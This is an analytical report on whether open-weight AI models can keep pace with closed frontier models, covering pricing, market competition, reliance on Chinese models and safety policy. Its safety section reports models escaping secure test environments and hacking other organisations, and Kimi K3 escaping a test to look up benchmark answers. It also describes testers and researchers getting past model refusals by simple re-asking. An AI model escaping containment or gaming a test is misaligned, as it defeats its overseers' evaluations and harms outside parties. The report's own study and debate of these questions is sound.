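| Just over 2.5 | grows without limit |

METR's result of 1.8 is close to the threshold, but it covers only one task and counts only people's time. Much of a research budget pays for experiments, which take time to run no matter who designs them. The value of s across a whole company is probably well below 1.8 today, though nobody has measured it.

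Followers can also buy access to the leaders' models, which breaks the loop as long as the best ones are for sale. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, though OpenAI itself pays only what it costs to run the models. Buying that much for 250 researchers on 250 working days a year would cost a follower $150 million at list prices, more than MiniMax spent on all its research compute in the year to September 2025.

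Automated research may also run into limits. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

Still, the trend supports worries about this loop. Ho thought in April that the gains from AI-assisted research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' AI research abilities are getting harder to measure, so outsiders might not notice when s approached the threshold.

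### Models kept from the public

A follower can't distil or do research with a model it can't use. In 2026 the leading companies repeatedly limited who could use their newest models. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and OpenAI offered vetted users a version of GPT-5.4 with strong hacking skills, according to *Release tension*. *Release tension* also suggests that such staggered releases may become normal, partly because they make models harder to copy. DeepLearning.AI reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* that GPT-5.6 went first to partners approved by the US government. In *AI #192*, Zvi complained that the public couldn't yet use Gemini 4 Carbon when Google announced it in October.

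These restrictions have usually lasted weeks or months. The public could use Fable 5 about two months after the limited launch of Mythos Preview, and outside researchers had tested GPT-5.6 Sol by October. Competition also makes restrictions hard to maintain. While Anthropic was still holding back Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, even though it was nearly as good as Mythos at carrying out cyberattacks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

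In the original lag model, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would go from 4 months behind to 10 if followers lost all the benefits of imitation. The lag would then stop growing.

Withholding models also weakens the revenue loop, since a company earns nothing from a model it doesn't release. This could change if a model became more valuable as a researcher than as a product. A leading company might then sell its second-best model to fund itself and keep the best one for its own research. Followers would be left with older tools, and s would matter much more. This combination seems the most plausible route to lock-in. An early sign would be a growing delay between when a company starts using a model internally and when it releases that model to the public.

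### Staff, ideas and a slower frontier

People and ideas move between companies, which makes it hard for a leader to keep an advantage. Epoch AI notes that researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, though others have gone from poorer employers to richer ones. Universities also supply ideas to competing companies. Chris Ré, who runs the Stanford laboratory Hazy Research, says his group's work led to the Mamba-based designs in some Chinese models, and that American companies use the same ideas but don't say so. If AI agents took over most research, fewer people might know how a company built its models, so less of that knowledge would spread when employees left.

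The open community can also recover faster than any one developer. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Western start-ups and researchers use each Chinese release as a stronger base to build on, a teacher model and a source of training data. If the releases stopped, their work would gradually fall behind. But if even one developer returned to the frontier and published its model, all of them would benefit at once, because anyone could download it. Chinese companies did roughly this after Meta's Llama 4 disappointed people in 2025.

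A slowdown at the frontier would help followers if their own budgets kept growing. Suppose the leader stopped raising its budget while a follower with a tenth as much doubled its own every year. After two years, the follower would have 40 percent of the leader's budget and be about 7 months behind, instead of 10. If both budgets stopped growing, the follower's lag would eventually rise to about 18 months, because the same gap in capability would take the leader longer to cover.

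Something like a slowdown has happened before. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for a record length of time, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which gave Meta time to match it with Llama 3.1 405B.

### Earlier predictions

People also expected open models to fail in early 2023, when many thought a few companies would control AI. That January, Ré accepted in *AI's Linux Moment* that one company might build a model able to do all economically valuable work, but he expected many models instead because companies would want tools built on their own data. He later recalled that colleagues had thought he was crazy, since there was only "one, not very good" open model. It scored 8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which closed models scored in the 70s and guessing would score about 25.

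As Ré predicted, there are now many open models, and the best are a few months behind the frontier. But revenue is concentrated, as others expected, with OpenAI and Anthropic earning far more than any open developer.

Meyer (2024) reported in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* that training costs were tripling every year. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute, had warned that the hardware for a single frontier model could in theory cost more than America's GDP by the mid-2030s. Philipp Schmid of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, expected the most capable models to be large and closed, alongside many small models for specific uses.

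The growth rate in Meyer's article was about right, though the $10 billion model that Amodei had thought possible by 2025 did not appear. Schmid was right that the strongest models would be closed, but open models also grew large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz, more than the 1 to 1.8 trillion reported for GPT-4.

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people became too optimistic. Ré wrote that the debate about whether to have open-source AI was over and that open-source AI was here to stay. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, began releasing models openly and cited DeepSeek as a reason. According to Tunguz, open models then stayed close to closed ones for nearly a year, until GPT-5.2 and Fable 5 put closed models clearly ahead. The optimists were right that a company with far less compute could come close to the leaders and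 that others would follow its example. But large budgets still mattered, and the leaders' spending on compute has multiplied since.

Lambert has seen many waves of hostility to open models come and go since ChatGPT, but that doesn't prove the latest warning wrong. Open development can end for good only once, so earlier predictions of its end would have failed even if the latest one is right.

The record is still some evidence about the size of the risk. If the chance of lock-in had been 50 percent each year from 2023 to 2026, open development would have had about a 6 percent chance of surviving all four years. At 10 percent a year, it would have had a 66 percent chance. Four years of survival are therefore strong evidence against a high, constant risk, but very weak evidence against a low one.

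Past recoveries are also weak evidence about a risk that is rising. In 2023, no model could do hours of research work by itself, so the feedback loop most likely to cause lock-in had not started. Each time open models caught up, a company was willing to pay for it: Meta in 2024, DeepSeek in 2025 and Moonshot in 2026. Matching a tenth of OpenAI's research compute would have cost about $500 million in 2024. A tenth of a frontier company's research budget is now about $1 billion, and the next company to try will probably need more.

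## What the end of open frontier models would mean for competition

If open developers fell behind for good, one effect would be less pressure on closed developers to keep prices down. An open-weight model limits what the owners of similar closed models can charge, even to customers who never use the open one. Without open models near the frontier, prices there would depend on how hard closed developers competed with one another.

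### How open models hold down prices

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), a study of the marketplace OpenRouter, found that Anthropic and its cloud partners offered the closed model Claude Sonnet 4 through five services in 2025, all at the same price. Sixteen companies offered the open model DeepSeek-V3, and each could set its own price. A company that hosts someone else's open model has no training costs to recover, so it makes money at any price above the cost of running the model. Competition among hosts therefore pushes the price towards that cost.

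In July 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, according to Hindustan Times. In August, DeepSeek raised its list prices for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first such rise for an open model. Other hosts already had the weights, so they didn't have to raise their prices too.

The cheapest host may be selling a worse product. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested six open models at competing hosts and found sharp differences in quality, speed and availability. One host's copy of a model performed almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price did not reliably predict quality. Licence fees can also raise the lowest price a host can afford to charge.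 If Moonshot collected 30 percent of hosts' revenue from Kimi K3, as it reportedly wants to, a host that spent 70 cents running the model would have to charge at least a dollar to break even.

Open models seem to hold down the price of closed models they can replace, though the best model can stay expensive until another matches it. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 and cost $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for o1. Eleven days later, OpenAI launched a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, at $1.10. OpenAI could not have built o3-mini in that time, but it could have changed the price. Its next large reasoning model, o3, still cost $10 that spring (Du, 2026, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*).

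Costs per task in July 2026 fit this pattern. In tests by Artificial Analysis, DeepSeek's most capable model cost an average of $0.04 per task, Kimi K3 $0.95 and Anthropic's Claude Fable $2.75. Openness explains only part of these differences, since Fable was the most capable of the three and DeepSeek designs its models to run cheaply. Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights, so no other host could offer the model at a lower price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) describes K3 as near the frontier in both capability and price.

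### Usage, revenue and market power

From May to September 2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter and collected about 96 percent of the revenue. Open models therefore earned about a sixth as much per token.

Open models have since taken over most of the traffic on OpenRouter. In June 2026, Tunguz put their share of tokens at 69 percent. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 percent of tokens in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026. Those companies' weekly volume still grew nearly fortyfold, but OpenRouter's total traffic grew about 110-fold.

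If open models still earned a sixth as much per token, their 69 percent share of tokens would bring in about 27 percent of revenue. The 96 percent figure is therefore probably out of date, though it still appeared in September 2026 in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. It handled just under 1 percent of spending on model access in 2025, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that it attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models. Its data leave out companies that run models on their own machines or buy directly from a host. Fireworks, one such host, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is about five times OpenRouter's entire traffic in July.

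Closed models earn more per token partly because people use them for different work. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that people tend to use closed models for high-value tasks and open models for cheap tasks that they run in large volumes. Half the developers in Mozilla's survey used both kinds.

But customers also kept paying for closed models that cost more and scored lower on tests. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B scored 75 percent on a science test where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67, and it cost $0.18 per million tokens compared with $2.00. GPT-4.1 still got far more use. Nagle and Yue suggest that the tests may miss qualities that matter at work, that switching takes effort, and that a large supplier is easier to hold responsible when something goes wrong. They also suggest that some customers wrongly believe using an open model exposes their data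 to competitors. Large enough savings can overcome these barriers. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

A company has market power if it can keep its prices well above its costs without losing many customers. Profit margins are better evidence of this than shares of revenue or tokens. Anthropic's gross margin is about 65 percent, compared with 26 percent at Z.ai, whose models anyone can host, but Anthropic also has to pay for its research out of that margin. Closed developers may have 96 percent of revenue simply because their products are better. Open models' share of tokens can rise even if closed developers have market power, because open models can take most of the cheap work and leave the expensive work to closed ones.

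Du finds that the market became much less concentrated between early 2023 and early 2026. A standard index, which sums the squares of companies' percentage market shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086, where a monopoly would score 10,000. This is weak evidence because Du had no data on sales volumes and had to estimate market shares indirectly.

Closed developers have recently been beating open ones on price too. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) identifies the most capable model a customer could buy at each of 201 budgets, from 1 percent to three times the cost of running GPT-5. The most capable model was open at 41 percent of those budgets in June 2026 but at 3 percent by the end of October. Most of the change came from two cheaper OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra.

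Village sells data tools that work with Claude and ChatGPT, and its result depends on the range of budgets it chose. With a wider range, open models won at 16 percent of budgets in October. The share has also swung before, falling from 52 percent in September 2025 to 26 percent in March 2026. The share doesn't measure sales or the savings from running a model on one's own hardware.

Still, a developer that felt safe from competition would have little reason to sell models this cheaply. The figures don't show whether OpenAI was responding to open models or to closed rivals such as Anthropic, whose Claude Haiku 5.5 is also an option at some of these budgets. If closed rivals were the main reason, prices would keep falling without open models.

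### Recovering the cost of a frontier model

Lower prices could have a downside if they made the next frontier model unprofitable. In a June 2026 passage quoted by Willison (2026), Dean Ball wrote that developers recoup much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors appear and profit margins shrink. Ball was objecting to government delays in releasing models, but an open model that caught up quickly would also shorten the profitable period by bringing competition sooner.

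Fast open followers could greatly reduce what a developer earns from a frontier model. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month in gross profit until a rival matches it, then $100 million a month. If a rival takes four months, the developer has just recovered its costs by then. If the rival takes two months, the developer has recovered only half and needs another ten months to earn the rest, by which time the model will probably be obsolete. A developer that expected this would spend less on its next model, and open followers would then have less to copy.

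So far, the leaders' accounts show little sign of this. Cloutier and colleagues agree that it would be disastrous for the leaders' margins if customers came to see models as interchangeable. But by their count, Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue after releasing its coding agent in May 2025, while open models were catching up. At a 65 percent margin, its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 would leave about $11 billion, roughly twice its spending on research compute that quarter if half of its compute went to research.

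Even without open models, closed rivals would also shorten the period when a model is profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic have been releasing a new model every 51 days on average, while the leading open models have mostly arrived two to four months behind the closed frontier. A model has often lost its lead to another closed model before an open one matched it. Keeping weights private also wouldn't stop a competitor, whether closed or open, from training on a model's answers.

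Taboga adds that customers pay for a whole service, including software tools, enough chips to answer quickly, and a contract with someone they can hold liable. Publishing weights gives rivals none of these. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3 because it ran short of computing capacity. A leader with a good service can therefore keep earning money from a model after an open one catches up. Taboga compares this with open-source software, which has coexisted with profitable closed software for three decades, but concedes the comparison is imperfect because training a model takes far more capital.

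Investors seemed to think K3 threatened other open developers most. Over the two days after its launch, Z.ai's shares fell 35 percent and MiniMax's 17 percent. Futures contracts tied to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not yet publicly traded, fell only 1.8 and 5 percent, respectively. These contracts may trade too thinly to be reliable, and other news was also moving the market. But the difference makes sense, because Z.ai and MiniMax sold models similar to K3 and had less to offer besides them.

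Competition can also make a leader work faster. A few days after K3's launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3. Some commentators suspect that American companies hold back finished models until a rival forces them to act, though Taboga found no public evidence for this.

Ball's argument would be stronger if open developers' lag behind the leaders fell to a few weeks, or if the leaders' revenue stopped growing. At present, the leaders are investing more each year even with open competitors a few months behind. Ending open releases would make those investments safer, but the leaders seem likely to keep investing without that protection.

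### Competition without open frontier models

If developers stopped releasing open models, customers could still choose among several closed developers, including Chinese companies that had stopped publishing their weights. Some closed models are already cheaper than strong open ones. Running the full set of Artificial Analysis tests in July cost $640 with xAI's closed Grok 4.5 and $2,437 with the open Kimi K3, though K3 scored higher. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the lead changes hands often, which makes it harder for any one seller to keep prices high.

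Nagle and Yue estimated what users of open models would have paid in 2025 if they'd had to switch to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Their extra spending would have been only 1.0 to 3.5 percent of OpenRouter's total revenue, or $350 million to $1.2 billion a year across the whole market. The actual increase would probably be larger, because the calculation assumes closed developers wouldn't raise their prices once the open models had gone. Open models also have a much larger share of use today than they did in 2025.

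Buyers would have less protection against price increases, even if prices didn't rise at once. Outside hosts can undercut the developer of an open model, but the owner of a closed model controls its price everywhere. A few owners could also avoid a price war more easily than dozens of hosts, even without an agreement. The antitrust exemption that the leading American labs want would give them more opportunities to coordinate.

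The effect on prices would be milder if open models continued but fell further behind closed ones. Hosts would still compete to sell older capabilities cheaply, but the owner of a new closed model would have longer before an open one matched it, perhaps a year instead of three or four months. Customers who compete with one another using the latest models would pay more, though those who could wait would lose little.

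If only small open models survived, routine work would stay cheap. In Village's October results, open models still won at only a few budgets, nearly all at the bottom of the range, and small models from Google and Xiaomi won most of these. Customers would lose an open alternative for the difficult tasks on which they spend the most per token. Open models had captured little of that spending, at least in 2025, so the size of the loss would depend on how much the possibility of switching had kept prices down.

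Without open frontier models, firms, universities and governments could no longer run and modify a model close to the current frontier. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Closed developers can offer some customisation, but Airbnb told congressional investigators that it found their models less flexible (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*).

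Customers of closed models also depend on decisions by the developer and its government. In 2026, Claude Fable was unavailable worldwide for three weeks after the US government tried to limit it to American citizens. Hindustan Times reported that the episode led many companies to try open models, which they could get from several hosts or run themselves.

Researchers who rely on a company's hosted model risk having it changed without their knowledge. Anthropic adopted a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. It changed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed it was entitled to make that decision. A university that has downloaded a model can at least be sure that the developer won't change its copy during an experiment.

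Few organisations can use this independence fully with the largest models. Kimi K3 fills about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla lists for running it uses at least 64 chips. In September, the best open model that fit on one server scored 10 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fit on a single chip scored 23 points below. Most customers therefore rely on a host even when the model is open. If their host fails or raises its prices, they can move to another without changing models. That matters because most firms concentrate their use on a single model, as Demirer and colleagues found.

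### Dependence on Chinese models

Much of the competition from open models comes from a few Chinese companies. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese models with open weights, by Mozilla's count. Open models received 60 percent of the tokens that American customers sent through OpenRouter, and most of those models were Chinese.

On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the US House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, published a report on this dependence. Their staff spent seven months studying Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops Cursor. They found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best closed models, and because no American open model matches them on both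 price and performance. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

The chairmen compare this to the case of Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment small American phone companies kept buying despite official warnings. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that models will be harder to remove, because companies can rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. They also describe open release as a Chinese strategy to create dependence and charge for it later. They cite the new licence terms for large users as a sign that the charging has begun.

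The comparison with phone networks works better for the removal of Chinese technology than for its supply. A phone network needs spare parts and updates from its supplier, but if a Chinese AI developer withdrew, American companies would lose only its future models. This could happen, since Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Companies that depend on Chinese releases would then face the closing window that Reflection AI warned about, but because of a decision in Beijing rather than rising costs.

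The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen would ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They would also stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on the models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes another proposal, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

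The chairmen also want a national programme to build American open-weight models. It would provide public computing power, shared testing facilities, and lawful access to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. That access would let open developers legally train in ways that closed companies' terms generally forbid, which could narrow the lag considerably. But the closed companies would be helping to train their competitors and would probably want payment.

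Uren supports building an American alternative but finds the chairmen vague about the security risks. They warn of problems that ordinary tests might miss, which Uren thinks could be true of any AI system. Uren worries more that American companies may lose to Chinese models that are good enough and far cheaper.

Bans on Chinese models would reduce dependence on them but also remove some competition. Taboga warns that a blanket ban would deny Western firms cheap models and ease the pressure on domestic suppliers. Taboga instead recommends different rules for Chinese online services and for Chinese weights that run on trusted local machines. The chairmen's bans are narrower and would let most private companies keep using Chinese models, but they could still have effects beyond government work. Cursor has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of the geopolitical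 risk.

The order of these steps matters, because the best American open model is still about three months behind the best Chinese one. If the bans took effect before an American programme produced a stronger model, federal contractors that wanted an open model would have to accept the weaker American one or buy from a closed developer that faced less competition.

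## What the end of open frontier models would mean for safety

Some people who worry that AI is becoming more dangerous would welcome the end of open frontier models, because nobody could then download the most capable models and misuse them. Others with the same worry think it would leave a few companies in control of a dangerous technology, with hardly anyone able to check what they were doing.

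### The case for keeping frontier models closed

The argument that closed models are safer has four premises:

1. Some future models will be able to do serious harm in the wrong hands.
2. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, and users can remove its safeguards.
3. The developer of a closed model can prevent much of the misuse that an open one would allow.
4. Without open models near the frontier, dangerous abilities will spread more slowly, and defenders will use the extra time.

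Few people reject the first premise outright, but similar warnings have come too early before. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert recalls that people called open weights extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and again after GPT-4 came out in 2023. He takes the danger of hacking more seriously because important computer systems are already clearly vulnerable. He accepts that this danger could make some future open releases morally doubtful.

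The second premise is the best supported. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, screen out harmful ones, ban users, repair weaknesses and withdraw the model. As AISI explains, the developer of an open model can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's machine. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking skills, the model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

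Closed models have had security failures too, which weakens the third premise. Lambert notes that outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos when only selected partners were supposed to have it. According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that some of their models had escaped from secure test environments and hacked other organisations, even though the weights were private.

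Closed models seem harder for outsiders to misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 with Claude. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most attempts but never got past Claude's. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result fits what AISI found with other open models.

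### The lag as preparation time

The fourth premise is that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, their developers can let defenders use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an open model with the same ability.

Suppose that on January 1, 2027, a closed model becomes the first that can reliably find serious flaws in widely used software, and its developer gives selected defenders access the same day. Anyone could download a model with the same ability on May 1, 2027 if open models lag by four months, or on January 1, 2028 if they lag by 12. The table shows how many flaws would remain on each date if defenders repaired 15 percent of the remaining flaws every month, a rate invented for illustration.

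| | Flaws left after 4 months | Flaws left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders start at once | 52% | 14% |
| Defenders start two months late | 72% | 20% |
| Defenders start at once, but a fifth of the flaws can't be repaired | 62% | 31% |

The longer lag helps a great deal in every row. Early access for defenders also matters more when the lag is short. A two-month delay in their access leaves an extra 20 percent of the flaws open when the lag is four months, but only about 6 percent when it is 12 months.

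In April 2026, selected partners got access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. By late September Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks on its own, so the defenders' head start was about five months. Epoch AI's cyber index puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, which suggests it was still somewhat weaker than Mythos. A flaw that has been found stays dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Lambert asked in April how much of the most important software defenders could fix in a few months, and what would never be fixed.

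Extra months would help much less against a biological attack. In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defences would take several years at best. If he is right, lengthening the lag from four months to 12 would achieve little, and guarding against such an attack would require keeping the model's weights private for years or permanently.

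A longer lag also doesn't delay a government that trains its own model. Amodei's greatest worry is that an authoritarian state will build more powerful models than America's, and he considers it irrelevant whether that state publishes the weights. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army.

### The case for keeping weights public

Supporters of open models argue that outsiders need weights to find out what is wrong with models, that closure would give a few companies great power with little scrutiny, and that defenders would lose tools they can run themselves. A letter that Microsoft organised in the summer of 2026 makes all three points. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories. They warned that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of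 them creates single points of failure. Many signatories, including Nvidia and Microsoft, profit when customers run open models, while Anthropic profits from a lack of good open alternatives.

Researchers can test some of a model's abilities without its weights. AISI has measured the hacking skills of frontier models since 2023, and the strongest have always been closed. But researchers need the weights to study or change the internal calculations that produce a model's answers. Olmo's public training data is especially useful for this field, called interpretability. For tracing a model's behavior to its source, an old model with its training data is more useful than a new one without it. If an Olmo model kept repeating a false claim, a researcher could search the training data for the source, train a small version without those documents, and see whether that version still repeated the claim.

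Recent weights matter more when researchers study the newest models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Anyone with enough chips can now rerun that test and examine what happens inside the model when it escapes. Outsiders can't do this with the models that escaped at OpenAI and Anthropic.

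AISI says only that certain types of safety work, including some by its own Model Transparency team, need access to weights. It does not specify how recent the weights must be. Much of the work on methods could probably use models that are a year old, so the end of open frontier releases would do it little harm at first. The harm would grow as the published models aged. A method that worked on them might fail on far more capable closed models, and only the companies that built those models could check.

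If developers kept publishing models about a year behind the frontier, researchers would avoid most of this loss and defenders would still get their preparation time. In his April essay, Lambert called a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models "a good balance". Closed developers could also let outsiders study their newest weights under supervision, but the developers would then choose the researchers and probably the research questions.

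Public weights also help governments understand each other's models. American testers can run Chinese weights on their own chips and look for the hidden problems that the House Homeland Security Committee's report warns about. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, testers could still send requests to any model on sale, as the British and American institutes apparently did with Kimi K3 before its weights came out. But they would learn less about how those models worked, and they would learn nothing about models that weren't on sale.

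The worry about concentrated power became more pressing after Mythos. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that limited releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies, while diverting money and attention from fixing weak computer systems. Anthropic, for instance, decided which defenders got a head start. Lambert objects that a single private company should not determine the security of infrastructure the world depends on.

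Open weights only partly address this. They let other people use and inspect a model, but the companies with the most chips can still run far more copies of it and have better models that they haven't released.

Open models have a more definite benefit for defenders, who can search their own software for flaws without sending it to another company, as they must with a closed model. Open models are also cheap. At advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5, compared with $46 for the open GLM-5.2, which got about as far, and $1.19 for the open DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse.

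Attackers pay the same low prices. The signatories of the industry letter expect broad access to favour defenders, but Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants tests before release to settle the question. Such tests can measure what a model can do, but they can't easily predict whether attackers or defenders will make better use of it, which also depends on how fast people repair their systems. A defender has to repair every serious flaw because an attacker may need only one. That seems a good reason to give defenders a head start, but a weaker reason never to give small organisations their own model.

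### How long high cost keeps dangerous abilities scarce

Both sides sometimes assume that dangerous abilities will stay rare because they are expensive. People who favour closure expect that only a few companies will be able to afford models with these abilities. Lambert, who defends open weights, estimated that running a model with 8 trillion parameters, roughly his guess for the size of Mythos, would take about 100 H100 chips and cost $10,000 a day. He argued that an open version would therefore help the best attackers, but not every teenager with an internet connection.

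That protection shrinks quickly. If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, the same work will cost about $770 a day after one year and $60 after two. Attackers can also pay a host for each request instead of renting 100 chips. Hosts can monitor and ban their customers, which preserves some control over the use of open models, but not over people who run their own copies.

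At the rate of cost decline used in the simple lag model, an ability that costs $1 billion to develop today will cost $10 million in about three years, so less wealthy developers could still release a model with it later. The cost barrier also disappears once a model's weights are released or stolen, because other people can then copy them for almost nothing.

Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, asks in *The Closing Window* whether governments could still restrain AI development if they one day decided they had to. The paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, considers an international agreement that would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute. Countries would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and let inspectors check how their owners used them. People could keep using existing models that were not dangerous.

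Such an agreement depends on dangerous models needing many chips to train. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If a dangerous model would take 200,000 H100s three months to train today, 1,000 could do it in the same time once the compute needed had fallen 200-fold. That would take nearly five years at the slowest of these rates, a little over two at 10-fold a year, and about 16 months at the fastest. Better chips would shorten all three times. Governments could lower the limit as training became more efficient, but they would have to find and monitor ever smaller clusters. Barnett writes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were ever enough.

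Reflection AI fears that soon only a few companies will be able to build frontier models. Barnett has nearly the opposite fear, that soon too many people will be able to build dangerous ones. Both could be right, because frontier models can become too expensive for newcomers to build while last year's abilities become cheap to reproduce. If the level of ability that makes a model dangerous stays fixed, high costs at the frontier will delay the spread of dangerous models but won't stop it.

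The end of open releases would probably lengthen that delay by an unknown amount, because followers would have fewer published methods and open models to learn from.

Barnett wants governments to be able to prevent the training of dangerous models, and would not be satisfied with keeping their weights private. Training takes perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Training also leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and no country has a reliable way to prove to its rivals that it has deleted them all. Barnett considers a public release of the weights almost impossible to reverse.

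Barnett also worries about the growing political influence of AI companies, but considers it reversible. Whether it is reversible is one of the main points dividing the two sides. If societies can later take power back from a few companies, it makes sense to accept some concentration of power now rather than risk a release that nobody can undo. But Barnett expects the companies to lobby against restraint, and notes that they might use their own models to sway public opinion. If they succeeded, their power could also become very hard to reverse.

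Some of the measures Barnett recommends would make open development harder. One would limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer those buyers towards cloud services, where chips are easier to track. Universities and small companies could still rent computing power but would find it harder to run open models without anyone's permission. The agreement itself would restrict research on training across many sites.

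### The debate over a ban

Governments could also end open releases directly. Restrictions could stop well-funded developers such as Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as well as start-ups.

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, people argued that the world's computer systems would not be ready for an open model with the same abilities. Lambert replied that they were turning a specific worry about hacking into a case against open models in general. He said they also assumed that open models would stay equally close behind in every skill, though nobody had properly measured how far they trailed in hacking. He asked for better measurements, an independent study of what Mythos had done for defenders, and perhaps rules for particular dangerous skills. He warned that a country that imposed a general ban would lose its influence over the technology while other countries kept developing it.

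In June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. Lambert cites a press report that Reflection AI's representative argued at a meeting that month for exempting open models, depending on their capabilities. Moonshot then launched Kimi K3, and the administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

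Anthropic did not sign the industry letter, but Amodei opposed a ban too. He wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are not the people likely to misuse them. Lambert had made almost the same point two weeks earlier, arguing that if China allowed a model that America had banned, criminals could easily get it anyway.

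Amodei and Lambert disagree about nearly everything else. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Lambert sees the campaign against distillation as Anthropic's attempt to use regulation against its competitors. He argues that if Anthropic's models are really so dangerous, the company should be able to secure its own service against copying. But both conclude that limits on dangerous open models would have to be international to work. Amodei thinks China might agree to some limits, because it has as much to fear from biological weapons as anyone else.

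The Straits Times reported that on August 4 the White House told companies it would not apply the review programme to Chinese open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described the exemption as covering lower-cost open models. Either way, the government chose not to test some of the models that nobody can withdraw after release. This is strange from a safety point of view, though a voluntary American programme could hardly have stopped a Chinese company from publishing its weights.

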